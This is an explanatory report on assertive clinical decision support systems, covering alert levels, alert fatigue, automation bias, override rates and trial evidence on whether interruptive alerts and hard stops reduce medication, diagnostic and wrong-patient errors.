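# Assertive Clinical Decision Systems and Human Oversight: Evidence on Reducing Medical Errors

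## What does it mean for a clinical decision system to be assertive?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, where clinicians write notes, place orders and see alerts, and it is most often used to check prescriptions. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the 1970s, when the programs were slow to use and were rarely used outside universities. By 2017, more than 90% of American hospitals had health records with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

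In this report, a clinical decision system's assertiveness means how readily it offers unrequested advice, how firmly it words that advice, and how hard the advice is to refuse. Assertiveness varies widely. Some systems give advice only when a doctor opens them, while others cover the screen, block an order, or change it with no doctor involved. A more assertive system may prevent medical errors, but it may also tire clinicians, mislead them, or displace their judgement.

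### One drug clash, six levels of force

A doctor might order trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a 74-year-old man who has a urinary infection and takes warfarin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting. The combination may make him bleed. According to the 2023 review *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, the antibiotic probably raises this risk in two ways, by disrupting gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting, and by inhibiting an enzyme that breaks warfarin down. In a study that the review summarises, Baillargeon and colleagues found that warfarin users aged 65 or older who took this antibiotic had 2.7 times the odds of a hospital stay for bleeding (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 5.05).

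The hospital's software can detect the drug interaction because warfarin is on the patient's drug list and the antibiotic is on the order screen. Systems differ in how they present this finding to the doctor.

The least assertive system warns a doctor about a drug interaction only if she asks. She opens an interaction checker, types in both drugs and reads the result. But a doctor who has forgotten that her patient takes warfarin has no reason to check.

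A passive icon removes that condition. A small coloured mark appears beside the order, and she can click it or ignore it. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, call an alert passive when it appears but requires no response. An interruptive alert requires one. A box opens over the order screen, and she has to answer or dismiss it before continuing. In the mildest form, one click closes the box and the order goes through.

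A soft stop is an interruptive alert that holds the order until the clinician either cancels it or overrides the alert and proceeds against the advice. The 2024 review *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* notes that some hospitals accept a click as an override, while others require a written reason. A hard stop prevents her from proceeding on her own. Either the software refuses the order outright or she needs a third party's approval; the 2018 review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist. The call takes time, but it brings in someone who may know more about a drug interaction than she does.

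Software more assertive than a hard stop acts without the doctor's approval. It could cancel the antibiotic and substitute amoxicillin, which has no significant known interaction with warfarin, and the doctor might learn of the change afterwards or never.

Hospitals already have software of this kind. Many German hospitals switch inpatients to drugs on the hospital's own list. Heidelberg's hospital found that one in five of these substitutions was wrong, and it built an algorithm to do the switching. Sutton and colleagues report that the algorithm handled 91.6% of 202 medication consultations automatically, with no errors. The task was narrow and its answers could be checked. Utah has gone further and become the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. In *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the board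 wants the pilot halted. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it had no plan to intervene.

The names of the levels are not standard. The 2021 study *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, which could be a soft stop on the scale above. A paper's label is therefore a poor guide to an alert's level, and it is more useful to check what the prescriber had to do to get past the alert.

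### Initiative, wording and force

Those levels mostly rank systems by force, but assertiveness also includes initiative and wording. Initiative is whether the system offers advice without being asked, and wording is how firmly it states that advice. For example, the same data can produce either "possible interaction" or "do not give: risk of major bleeding". A system can be high on one part of assertiveness and low on another.

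| System | Initiative | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction checker that the doctor opens | None | Often blunt | None |
| Coloured icon beside the order | High | Little or none | None |
| Pop-up suggesting an extra blood test | High | Mild | Low: one click closes it |
| Required field in the order form | High | Neutral | High: no entry, no order |
| Drug or test missing from the menu | No message at all | None | Very high |
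| Automatic substitution | High | Perhaps a notice afterwards | Total |

People tend to overlook the rows near the bottom of the table, because a system can constrain doctors without being conspicuous. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes a Yale team's review in which some hard stops were pop-ups and others were less intrusive fields that the doctor had to fill in. Removing an option is even less conspicuous. The 2020 review *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* covers three studies in which hospitals removed a test or other order from the ordering menu. Doctors had no message to read or override, and they ordered fewer tests.

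Keeping the parts separate matters when reading trials. A hospital that replaces a passive icon with a hard stop usually makes the warning more conspicuous, rewords it, and makes it harder to refuse. If prescribing then improves, the comparison alone cannot show which change caused the improvement.

### How the software arrives at a warning

Three kinds of system now produce these alerts, and they go wrong in different ways.

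A rule-based system applies IF-THEN statements that people wrote, and anyone can read a rule to see why it fired. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes such a system in two Riyadh hospitals. The software links a patient's health record and lists of current and past drugs to a store of medical knowledge. Part of that store came with the ordering system, and the hospitals' clinical pharmacists adapted the rest to local practice. For the man on warfarin, the rule is roughly: IF warfarin is on the active drug list AND the new order is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, THEN show the bleeding warning.

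A clinical decision system is also only as reliable as the record entries it reads. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to ensure that patients who had lost their spleen were vaccinated. The alert depended on the operation being listed in the patient's problem list, but it was missing from that list for 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy".

Developers train a predictive model on thousands of past records, including vital signs, blood tests and outcomes, instead of giving it such a rule. The model learns which patterns preceded deterioration. For a new patient it produces a number, say a 12% risk of needing intensive care within a day. Someone has to choose the cut-off for an alert. This patient would trigger one at a cut-off of 10% but not 15%. A lower cut-off catches more of the patients who will get worse but also raises more false alarms, and the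 balance between the two largely determines whether the alert is worth having. It can be hard to find out why the model produced a particular number, which is why Sutton and colleagues use the term "black boxes".

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read notes and write advice in ordinary language. Software gives it the notes, drug list and test results with an instruction, such as to list any unsafe prescriptions and grade each by urgency. The model writes an answer, and another program, often a simple rule, determines whether the answer appears on the doctor's screen. The model can use information that a rule would miss, such as a sentence in a letter about another hospital starting warfarin last week. But it does not check a fixed list of drug interactions unless someone connects it to one. It may also give different answers to the same record, or write fluently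 about something that is not in the record.

### Which errors each kind can catch

A slip occurs when a doctor intends the right action but makes a mistake carrying it out, such as meaning to order 1 milligram and picking 10 from the menu. A wrong judgement is a mistaken plan that she carries out as intended. A failure to act occurs when something that should be done is not.

Rules work well for slips because people can write down dose limits, allergies and known interactions in advance. The warfarin case could be a slip (she forgot the warfarin) or a wrong judgement (she did not know about the interaction). The rule catches both because it compares the drugs without considering why they were prescribed. Ignoring the reasons also causes false alarms. In Riyadh, a doctor who needed to prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin and combined several tablet strengths to make up the dose could set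 off a dose-range alert.

Rules can also catch failures to act when the missing step is routine. AHRQ gives the example of a patient who gets no treatment to prevent clots after a joint replacement. Predictive models are meant to catch a less routine failure, in which a patient is getting worse and nobody notices.

Diagnostic errors are harder for decision systems to address. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a fever and a red, swollen leg. Doctors diagnosed a skin infection and gave antibiotics. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they suspected a clot in the lungs. The next morning, surgeons operated for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue beneath the skin. A drug-interaction rule would not have helped. A predictive model might have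 flagged the decline without identifying its cause, and a language model that read the notes might have suggested the right diagnosis. However, AHRQ finds less evidence for decision support in diagnosis than in prescribing.

Errors seldom fit neatly into one type. Marx and colleagues counted an average of 6.7 contributing factors for each diagnostic error. In 40 of the 52 affected patients, doctors failed to consider the right diagnosis or considered it late, and in 31 they failed to order a necessary test or ordered it late. Software that corrects one of these faults may not prevent the error.

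### How common the errors are

The broadest figure for medication harm comes from a review for the World Health Organization, *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024). It pooled 100 studies of 487,162 patients and found that one in 20 suffered preventable harm from medication. The rate was 4% in high-income countries and 7% in low- and middle-income ones. About a quarter of the preventable harm was severe or life-threatening.

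Errors are more common than harm, because the usual definition of a medication error also covers events that could have hurt someone but didn't. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, found errors in 28% of prescriptions for children in hospital and in 32% of the doses staff gave. At least one error affected 54% of the children. The share of prescriptions with errors ranged from 1.5% to 65.6% across individual studies, so the pooled figure of 28% is a poor guide to the rate at any particular hospital.

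In *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, Newman-Toker (2025) gives diagnostic error rates of 7.2% among hospital inpatients, 5.2% in emergency departments and 6.3% in primary care. He estimates that about 909,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled as a result, with a plausible range of 684,000 to 1.17 million. Some of the evidence is thin. The inpatient rate comes from a single academic hospital in Boston. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) points out that a much-publicised estimate of more than 7.4 million misdiagnosed patients in American emergency departments was extrapolated from four small studies done outside the country.

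Other studies found different rates. The 2021 study *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* found a missed diagnostic opportunity in 4.3% of 2,057 consultations in English general practice. Marx and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 15% of 347 Swiss inpatients, double the Boston rate. Part of that gap exists because the Boston figure includes only harmful errors. Counting only those lowers the Swiss rate to 12% (43 of 347 patients). Marx and colleagues also counted missed opportunities in patients who never received a final diagnosis.

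Trained reviewers also disagree with each other. The two Swiss reviewers read the same records but independently agreed on an error in only 18 patients. Most of the other errors came from the 48 cases on which they first disagreed.

How researchers count errors can matter more than any of this. Newman-Toker cites two studies from the same two emergency departments in which measured harm from misdiagnosis was 18 times higher when researchers followed patients over time with phone calls than when they reviewed past charts. In cancer, the error rate can exceed 50% if a short delay counts as an error and drop below 10% if only a long one does. Rates also vary by disease. The 2025 paper *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. National totals are therefore a poor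 way to judge a decision system. A fair test compares patients treated with and without the system and counts errors the same way in both groups.

### Two ways the human check fails

Unless the software acts alone or prevents people from overriding its decision, someone still has to weigh its advice and may give it too little or too much weight.

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were irrelevant or wrong. A doctor might close a warfarin warning because the last thirty alerts were trivial. TechTarget reports that clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts. One likely reason is the number of alerts they receive. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 65% of inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful drug combination, so a checker that flagged every combination could produce alerts for most patients on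 a ward.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output in place of one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the doctor follows wrong advice. For example, the system recommends stopping warfarin, and she stops it in a patient whose heart valve will clot without it. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Perhaps another clinic prescribed the warfarin and nobody entered it in the record, so no warning appeared and she assumed there was no problem. Experiments have measured how often clinicians make these errors.

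The same doctor can have both problems. She may click past interaction alerts all day and still assume that the software would have stopped her if a dose were dangerous. Reducing one problem can also worsen the other. Fewer alerts cause less fatigue, but if a system rarely interrupts and is usually right, doctors may trust it even when it is wrong.

### Changed behaviour, fewer errors, better outcomes

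Suppose a hospital installs the warfarin alert and doctors cancel more of these orders. The number of cancelled orders is a process outcome, a measure of what clinicians did. More cancellations do not establish that doctors made fewer errors, because some of the cancelled orders may have been right. A patient can need that antibiotic despite the risk, with closer blood tests. Patient outcomes measure what happened to patients, such as recovery, complications or death, and they may not improve even if doctors make fewer errors.

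Penn Medicine, the Philadelphia health system, tested almost exactly this alert, a nearly hard stop against prescribing warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. Doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But four patients temporarily went without a drug they needed, and the university's review board ended the trial after six months. None of the four came to harm. The trial's main outcome was what doctors ordered, so it could not show whether fewer patients bled.

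Much of the research on prescribing alerts measures changes in prescribing, not effects on patients. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 found better prescribing. Only 10 or 11 (the paper gives both numbers) reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. One such benefit was fewer disturbances of the heart's electrical rhythm, which are a risk factor for cardiac arrest but not an arrest itself. The randomised trials, which have a stronger design, found better prescribing less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56).

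A drop in prescribing errors might not show up in patient outcomes, because current systems do not prevent errors at later stages of medication use, as AHRQ notes. Panagioti and colleagues attribute 53% of preventable medication harm to prescribing and 36% to monitoring and reporting, so even an alert that prevented every prescribing error would leave nearly half of that harm.

The other obstacle is sample size. Panagioti and colleagues' figures imply that about 7 in 1,000 patients suffer severe preventable harm from a prescription, assuming that harm is equally severe at every stage. Even if a system halved this rate, a trial would need roughly 7,000 patients per arm to have the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a reduction of one tenth, it would need more than 200,000 per arm. Cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign whole groups (such as all patients of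 one clinic) to each arm, generally need even more patients because those in the same group tend to resemble one another.

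## When is an alert worth the interruption?

Interruptive alerts take a clinician's attention whether they are right or wrong. Their worth therefore depends heavily on their positive predictive value, the share that point to a real problem. This share can be low even when the software detects most errors, because most orders contain no error.

### Rare errors, many false alerts

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate (the proportion of orders that contain an error), sensitivity (the proportion of those errors that trigger an alert), and specificity (the proportion of correct orders that don't trigger one).

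Suppose doctors write 1,000 orders and 20 of them contain an error. This rate matches the most conservative estimate in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), that 1 in 50 prescriptions is inappropriate. If the software has a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 16 of the 20 errors and misses four. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 correct orders. The doctors see 114 alerts, of which 16 (14%) are right.

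If specificity rises to 99%, the 16 true alerts remain but only about 10 false ones do, and 62% of alerts are right. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

Better sensitivity would help much less. Even if the software caught all 20 errors, only 17% of its alerts would be correct at 90% specificity. The base rate also matters a great deal. If 100 of the 1,000 orders contained an error, the first version of the software would raise 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, making 47% of its alerts correct. A rule that is useful on a ward where an error is common can therefore be a nuisance where that error is rare.

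Real systems can do worse than 14%. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, only 105 of 1,799 displayed alerts (5.8%) were both appropriate in content and relevant to the patient. The hospital's ward pharmacists made 244 interventions, 158 from their own review of the patients' drugs and 86 from the alerts.

### A rule for deciding when to interrupt

An alert that is usually wrong may still be worth showing if the error is dangerous and a false alert does little damage. A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. It is an illustration and nobody has validated it for clinical use. Interrupt if:

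p·a·H > (1 − p)·f·D + c

The left side is the expected benefit: p is the chance that the alert is correct (its positive predictive value), a is the chance that the doctor acts on a correct alert, and H is the harm she prevents by doing so. On the right side, f is the chance that she acts on a false alert, D is the harm that results, and c is the burden of interrupting her. For the warfarin alert, H would be a bleed and D would be an infection not treated with the antibiotic it needs.

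A more forceful alert raises both a and f, because a doctor who cannot easily get past it is more likely to comply whether it is right or wrong. As an invented example, suppose H = 100, D = 50 and c = 1, with a = 0.5 and f = 0.1 for a soft stop, and a = 0.95 and f = 0.9 for a hard stop. The table gives the net benefit per alert shown.

| Chance that the alert is right | Soft stop | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|
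| 14% | 7.0 − 4.3 − 1 = +1.7 | 13.3 − 38.7 − 1 = −26.4 |
| 62% | 31.0 − 1.9 − 1 = +28.1 | 58.9 − 17.1 − 1 = +40.8 |

With these values, a soft stop is better than no alert when p is above 11%, and a hard stop is better than no alert when p is above 33%. A hard stop is better than a soft stop only when p is above 47%. A hospital that compared its hard stop only with having no alert would therefore use it between 33% and 47%, where a soft stop would be better.

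Designers often have to accept more missed errors to get higher specificity. Suppose the 99% version catches only 12 of the 20 errors, while the looser version catches 16. As a soft stop, the 99% version still gains about 530 points per 1,000 orders, compared with about 200 for the looser one. If the averted harm were 300 instead of 100, the looser version would gain slightly more. Whoever sets the cut-off for a sepsis model or a language model faces the same choice.

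The rule credits the alert with preventing errors that the doctor would have noticed anyway. It also assumes that she either follows the alert or ignores it, when she might keep the order and add a blood test. And it compares an interruption only with no warning, although an icon or a pharmacist's phone call might be enough.

A single value for H doesn't show how unevenly the benefit is spread across alerts. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) used an expert panel's estimates to model electronic prescribing alerts in Massachusetts clinics. They estimated that 331 alerts were needed to prevent one adverse drug event (an injury from a medicine), and that 10% of the alerts probably accounted for 60% of the events prevented. *Clinically Inconsequential Alerts* (Genco, Forster and Flaten, 2016) found that prescribers in an emergency department had to see more than 123 unnecessary opioid alerts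 for each adverse drug event prevented.

Those ratios look acceptable if we consider only the time alerts take. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took clinicians about 71 hours, or roughly five seconds per alert. At that rate, 331 alerts would take less than half an hour, which is little time to spend preventing one injury. False alerts may do more harm by affecting how the doctor responds to the next alert, which the rule also ignores because it treats each alert in isolation.

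### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and put the rate at 90% (95% confidence interval 85 to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates it at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million alerts of all kinds at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Clinicians overrode 95% of all the alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%.

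A high override rate does not by itself mean that clinicians are careless, because the rate does not distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. In the worked example, where 14% of alerts are true, a doctor with perfect judgement would override the other 86%.

To find out whether alerts are worth the interruption, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review the records and judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 such studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The share was at least 63.4% for drug-allergy alerts and ranged from zero to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the variation probably comes more from differences in the alerts and the criteria than from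 inconsistent judging.

Two of the studies found very different proportions of overrides to be appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Many of the others exposed patients to serious risks, such as sharp falls in blood pressure. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that are risky for people with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts, an unremarkable rate, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of the sampled overrides appropriate.

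Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at adverse drug events found more of them after such overrides.

Even the favourable figures may be too generous. One of the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert is "will monitor", and reviewers often accept it as appropriate. But Hussain and colleagues cite a finding from the Harvard practices that records contained evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where the prescriber had promised it.

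Researchers also measure acceptance of alerts in two different ways. Some count only clicks inside the alert box, such as "discard order". Others search the record for later corrections, so a doctor who dismisses a warfarin warning and then lowers the dose counts as having accepted it. In three studies that used both methods on the same alerts, including later changes raised acceptance from 26% to 41%, from 40% to 66% and from 18% to 47%. Counting only clicks misses some real corrections, while searching the record may include changes the doctor would have made without an alert. Readers therefore need to know which method a study used to interpret its override rate.

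### Measuring alert fatigue

People usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, an idea from aviation and nuclear power, where it was once called the cry-wolf effect. Hussain and colleagues mention a 1997 plane crash that investigators attributed to it. Control tower staff had disabled a minimum-altitude alarm because it gave so many false alerts.

The idea of alert fatigue is popular in medicine but poorly measured. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy. Twelve of the 22 reported alert numbers and ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*,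 an interview study, points out that much of this work assumes fatigued clinicians dismiss alerts without considering them, but click logs cannot confirm this assumption.

Ray and colleagues propose a stricter measure of alert fatigue, defining it as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it separates fatigue from other reasons for inappropriate overrides. They describe a study in which interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Clinicians who were simply tired of alerts would probably override every type at similar rates. These clinicians may instead have underestimated drug interactions, in which case the remedy is a clearer warning about severity. Cutting the number of alerts could leave some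 dangerous combinations unflagged.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed test of how alert fatigue might work. It compared two explanations using about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they can sort. The second is desensitisation, in which they stop noticing an alert because they have seen it before. If desensitisation is the cause, responses to an alert should fall steadily after its launch.

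The results favoured overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. The likelihood of acceptance fell a further 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year). The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six newly launched reminders did not decline over time, although Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to trial-recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

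Acceptance of drug alerts was already below 1%, so it could not fall much further. The study was also observational, and it counted clicks without assessing whether the ignored reminders mattered, though a clinician may have good reason to ignore the fourth reminder about the same flu vaccine.

Still, the 30% figure gives a rough idea of how fatigue could affect the decision rule. In the example with 14% true alerts, one extra reminder per visit would lower a from 0.5 to 0.35, and the soft stop's gain of 1.7 would become a loss of 0.4. A tired doctor may also dismiss more false alerts. If f fell by 30% as well, the soft stop would still gain 0.9, about half the original gain. Either way, adding a marginal alert makes a hospital's existing alerts less useful, and a committee that approves alerts one at a time can easily miss this.

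### Remedies that hospitals have tried

One remedy is tiering, or matching an alert's force to the severity of the risk. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction checker. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that tiered them and 10% at the one that showed them all alike. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but the tiered hospital made those alerts hard stops, so the 100% mostly reflects the lack of a choice. Compliance with moderately severe alerts is more informative, and it was again 29% against 10%. But these were different hospitals with different order-entry systems, so tiering may not explain the whole gap.

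Hussain and colleagues reviewed 39 papers and found that none of three design changes clearly raised acceptance: tiering alerts, requiring a reason for an override, or offering a shortcut to the corrected order. Sending the alert to a pharmacist seemed to help. Among the 22 studies that searched records for later corrections, prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice that interrupted them in a pop-up and 61.6% of the advice that reached them in other ways, most often through a pharmacist.

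There are several plausible reasons. A pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts before anyone calls the doctor, and doctors are used to taking advice about drugs from pharmacists. A colleague may also phrase the advice more politely than an alert in red capital letters. However, the comparison covers only seven alternatives to pop-ups, and several of them dealt with matters such as antibiotic choice or doses for patients with kidney disease, where the advice itself may have been better.

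Pharmacists can also review alerts after doctors override them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists advised a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of that advice. The pharmacists rarely interrupted doctors unnecessarily, but they had to read about 30 overrides to find one that needed action. Unless the hospital also improves the alert rules, routing alerts to pharmacists only passes the false ones to someone else. At this hospital, prescribing two types of anticoagulant together produced almost half of the alerts, so refining that one rule could have removed much of the work.

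The bluntest remedy is to switch alerts off. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of alerts accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

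Clinicians did not pay more attention to the other alerts, as the hospital had hoped they would. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of duplicate-drug warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but this may be because clinicians had always accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones, and the data from before the change could not separate the two. The number of orders that clinicians erased after a lone interaction alert fell from 398 to 175, and nobody checked how many of the lost corrections had mattered. A rising acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that removing alerts made patients safer.

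Choosing alerts for a particular setting has better support. Doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate, according to the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. It describes a multicentre study of 9,887 patients in which intensive care units showed doctors only the interaction alerts highly relevant to intensive care. Staff gave 12 to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and properly monitored more of those they did give. Patients also spent less time in intensive care. The units made the change in random order, so this is stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparison in Baltimore.

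By contrast, the evidence for ordinary interaction checkers is poor. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies, seven of them randomised. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval includes both a substantial benefit and some harm. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* is more favourable to selective systems, linking improved or targeted medication alerts to fewer errors and adverse drug events, with moderate strength of evidence.

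Hospitals are reluctant to remove alerts. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Melissa Baysari of the University of Sydney describes a five-year study across five Australian hospitals, which found that switching on drug interaction alerts did not reduce clinically relevant interactions or harm. Her team had trouble finding hospitals that would leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they were a safety net. She argues that adding more alerts shifts responsibility from the hospital to the clinician, who then takes the blame for missing the one that mattered.

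## Do interruptive alerts and hard stops prevent mistakes?

Hospitals can respond to ignored alerts by showing fewer of them or by making them harder to ignore. Few trials have tested the effect of more forceful alerts by giving some clinicians a mild version of an alert and others a forceful version. The best known ran between 2006 and 2011. Later studies mostly also found that more forceful alerts change what clinicians do, but the evidence that they make patients safer is much weaker.

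### A pop-up compared with an icon

One of the cleanest comparisons is a trial published in 2025 from three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but not every clinic screened all its patients for that risk. As each patient checked in, a predictive model used diagnoses, drugs, past visits and demographic data to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate reached 2%, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two alerts. Both placed a warning in the summary panel of the patient's record, and the clinician could hover over it to see more. One of them also automatically opened a window with the same content, which the clinician had to dismiss or respond to.

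Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 visits with only the panel warning (4%). After allowing for differences between clinicians, the odds of a decision to screen were 17.7 times as high with the pop-up (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8).

The effect on documented assessments was smaller. Reviewers found an assessment in the notes for 63 of the 289 pop-up visits (22%) and 11 of the 307 others (4%). Nearly half of the decisions to screen in the pop-up group had no assessment in the notes, compared with one of 12 in the other group. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, and others may have clicked "yes" to close the window.

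The panel warning may have had no effect. A year earlier, when neither alert was in place, clinicians in the same clinics documented an assessment in 7.7% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk, compared with 4% in the panel group. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure came from searching the notes for typical phrases.

Neither group had a documented suicidal thought, suicide attempt or psychiatric admission within 30 days, so the trial shows only a change in behaviour. If the model was right that each of the 561 patients had at least a 2% risk of attempting suicide, about 11 or more would be expected to have done so. Either the model overstated the risk in these clinics or the records missed attempts that other hospitals treated.

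A trial of the pop-up's effect on suicide attempts would have to be very large. If 0.5% of such visits preceded an attempt and the pop-up halved that rate, researchers would need more than 9,000 visits per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the trial's pace, these clinics would take about 16 years to supply those visits.

The model kept interruptions low by flagging 8% of visits, or four to six a day, compared with about 60 a day under universal screening. Clinicians who saw a pop-up at every visit might have responded less often.

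### Checking that the order is for the right patient

A clinician with several records open can easily place an order in the wrong one. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a clinician who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn instead of his mother. In another case, a team treating a patient in cardiac arrest opened someone else's record, followed the "do not resuscitate" order in it, and let the patient die.

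Hospitals used to count wrong-patient orders from voluntary reports, which suggested about nine a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) found far more by searching the ordering system for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. One in six clinicians had placed at least one.

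This method counts only near misses, which are errors that the clinician noticed and corrected. It leaves out the wrong orders that nobody caught, which are the ones most likely to hurt someone. Both kinds of error usually begin with the wrong record, so a safeguard that prevents one probably prevents the other, but the data cannot confirm this.

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. A second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and confirmed them with a single click. The third group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age to unlock the order screen.

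The single click lowered the odds of a near miss by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and typing lowered them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). Typing may have worked better because a click soon becomes automatic, whereas a clinician has to look at the patient's name to type the initials.

Typing also added 6.6 seconds to each session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). Near misses are rare, with roughly 90 per 100,000 ordering sessions in a later trial described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do electronic health records cause patient mixups*. At that rate, typing would prevent about 36 near misses per 100,000 sessions and take 183 hours, or around five hours of clinicians' time for each one prevented.

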